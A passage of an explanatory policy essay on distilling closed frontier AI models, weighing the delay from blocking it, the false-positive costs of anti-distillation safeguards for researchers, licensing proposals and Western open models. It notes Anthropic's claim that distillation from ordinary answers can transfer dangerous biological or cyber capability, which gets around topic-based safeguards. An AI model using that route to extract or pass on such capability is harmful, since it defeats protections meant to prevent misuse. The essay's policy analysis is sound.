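- **Other teachers.** Suppose that learning from Alder's model would bring Birch's release forward by six months, and that learning from the best open-weight model would bring it forward by five. Blocking Alder's model then costs Birch one month. Birch could also turn to another closed provider with weaker defences.
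- **Birch's own progress.** Losing its teacher might push Birch to do more research. If its models then improved 10% faster than closed ones, it would gain an extra 1.4 points a year and make up a 3.5-point loss in two and a half years. A 7-point loss would take five years.

The size of the delay is a guess, because nobody has measured how much of any Chinese model's ability comes from distillation. An average delay also hides differences between skills. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* describes the benefits as very uneven, with the largest gains in skills that a developer lacks a full process of its own to train. Controls at the source could therefore barely delay Birch's progress in mathematics but set back its coding agent by much more than six months.

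A temporary delay may still improve safety. If the next intermediary would make it easier to find flaws in software, a three-month delay would give defenders time to find and fix some of those flaws first, though the benefit depends on whether they use that time.

### What tighter control costs lawful users

Anthropic ran into one of these drawbacks when it released Fable 5 in June 2026. The model had safeguards against requests that looked like attempts to develop competing AI models, and Anthropic at first didn't tell users when those safeguards had affected an answer. A researcher testing Fable 5 could have mistaken the effect of a safeguard for a weakness of the model. WinBuzzer (2026) reported that Anthropic apologised within days for making "the wrong trade-off". It promised that suspected distillation requests would visibly go to the older Claude Opus 4.8 instead.

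According to The Straits Times, Anthropic puts the safeguards' false positive rate at less than 0.1%. If that means up to one innocent request in a thousand, and the errors are independent, a researcher who sends 500 test prompts has up to a 39% chance of triggering at least one false alarm:

$$1 - 0.999^{500} \approx 0.39$$

The errors probably aren't spread evenly either. Unlike someone asking for a recipe, a university group that has Claude grade thousands of answers, or asks it to explain its reasoning, looks very much like a distiller. So among researchers, those who study language models are the most likely to trigger the safeguards.

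Preserved thinking also creates work for ordinary developers. Software that shortens old messages to save space, inserts reminders or changes the available tools partway through a conversation may now cause errors. Anthropic offers other ways to do each. Developers who remove the affected blocks instead may pay for many more output tokens, because Claude no longer has its earlier reasoning.

Hiding the reasoning also makes it harder for outsiders to check accusations of copying, because tests like the one by Rawat and colleagues can fail when run only on a reasoning model's final answers. The public then has to rely more on the provider's word about who copied its traces.

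Stricter enforcement could affect many companies that nobody has accused of fraud. In Interconnects, Lambert writes that most start-ups and research groups with fewer resources than xAI have very likely distilled Claude, GPT or Gemini to some extent, and that providers have largely not enforced their bans. Before the recent Chinese cases, he knew of only one prominent case of a provider restricting corporate accounts. A provider that suddenly enforced its ban on everyone would cut off Birch as well as researchers who make small tools and public datasets.

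### Selling access to the teacher

Sequoia Capital instead proposes a legal route, in which closed developers would sell verified companies in the West and allied countries the right to train on their models' answers. Each licence would cover defined abilities and could exclude the most sensitive biological and cyber skills. Providers would meter and audit use, and the licensed version could lag behind the newest model. Sequoia has an interest in the proposal because it invests in AI companies, some of which might buy these rights. Still, the proposal addresses an oddity in the current rules. Thinking Machines could lawfully train Inkling on answers from Kimi K2.5, but doing the same with Claude or GPT would have broken their terms.

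Companies will want the licence only if the delay is fairly short. If free open-weight models trail the frontier by four months, few companies would pay for general abilities that are six months old, although they might pay for a particular skill that the free models lack. If blocking stretched the lag to seven or ten months, a six-month-old teacher would be worth licensing. Licensing would therefore work better alongside strong defences than in place of them.

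Sequoia would let buyers publish the models they train. But if Cedar bought a licence from Alder and published its model, Birch could learn from Cedar's weights without using fraudulent accounts. Alder could forbid publication, or require Cedar to pass on a ban on distillation, but such terms lose their effect as soon as one person passes the model on without them. Metering would let Alder count the answers Cedar bought, but not track what happened to them afterwards.

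Alder may also not want to sell, because it would be helping a customer build a cheaper rival and would have to charge enough to cover the resulting loss. Sequoia suggests that if no voluntary market develops, the US government could make such access a condition of major federal AI contracts. Alder could then choose between the contract and its exclusivity, but a developer that doesn't depend on federal money could ignore the condition.

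### Building better open models in the West

Sequoia also wants stronger Western open-weight models, and names Thinking Machines, Nvidia's Nemotron and the start-up Reflection as promising. Such models would give Cedar a supplier that Beijing couldn't cut off. But Nemotron and Inkling both learned partly from Chinese open-weight models, so the Western supply depends on the Chinese one. Lambert estimates that a replacement would take more than six months to build and win users, which is probably optimistic if it also can't learn from Chinese models.

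A stronger Western model would also be available to everyone, including Birch and people who want to misuse it. Wildeford and Bearman worry about a related effect. Some developers judge a release's safety by how much risk it adds to what is already available. If distilled Chinese models raise that baseline, American developers can justify riskier releases. Thinking Machines made this kind of comparison before publishing Inkling.

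### Leaving distillation alone

One argument for tolerating distillation, which Lambert attributes to the investor Kevin Xu, is that Chinese companies may never learn the techniques they would need to take the lead if they depend on American models to stay close to the frontier. Cutting them off would widen the American lead at first but might make them stronger competitors later. People make the same argument about chip controls.

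There is good reason to doubt the argument's assumption that distillation replaces research. DeepSeek showed with R1 that it could develop its own reinforcement-learning methods. A company can distill a competitor's model and use the computing power this saves for original research.

Tolerating distillation would also do nothing about misuse. Anthropic says its research found that a model distilled from a frontier model can help achieve dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even when the harvested exchanges contain little about those subjects. If so, blocking dangerous questions isn't enough, because a distiller can get the underlying ability from answers to ordinary ones. Anthropic has a commercial reason to make this claim, but outside researchers could test it by using open-weight models as teachers.

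Lambert objects to treating all distillation as an attack, but he still wants providers to protect their APIs and asks them to share more about why this is so hard. Under that approach, Alder would ban false accounts and encrypt its reasoning, but wouldn't secretly change the answers it gives to a university lab.
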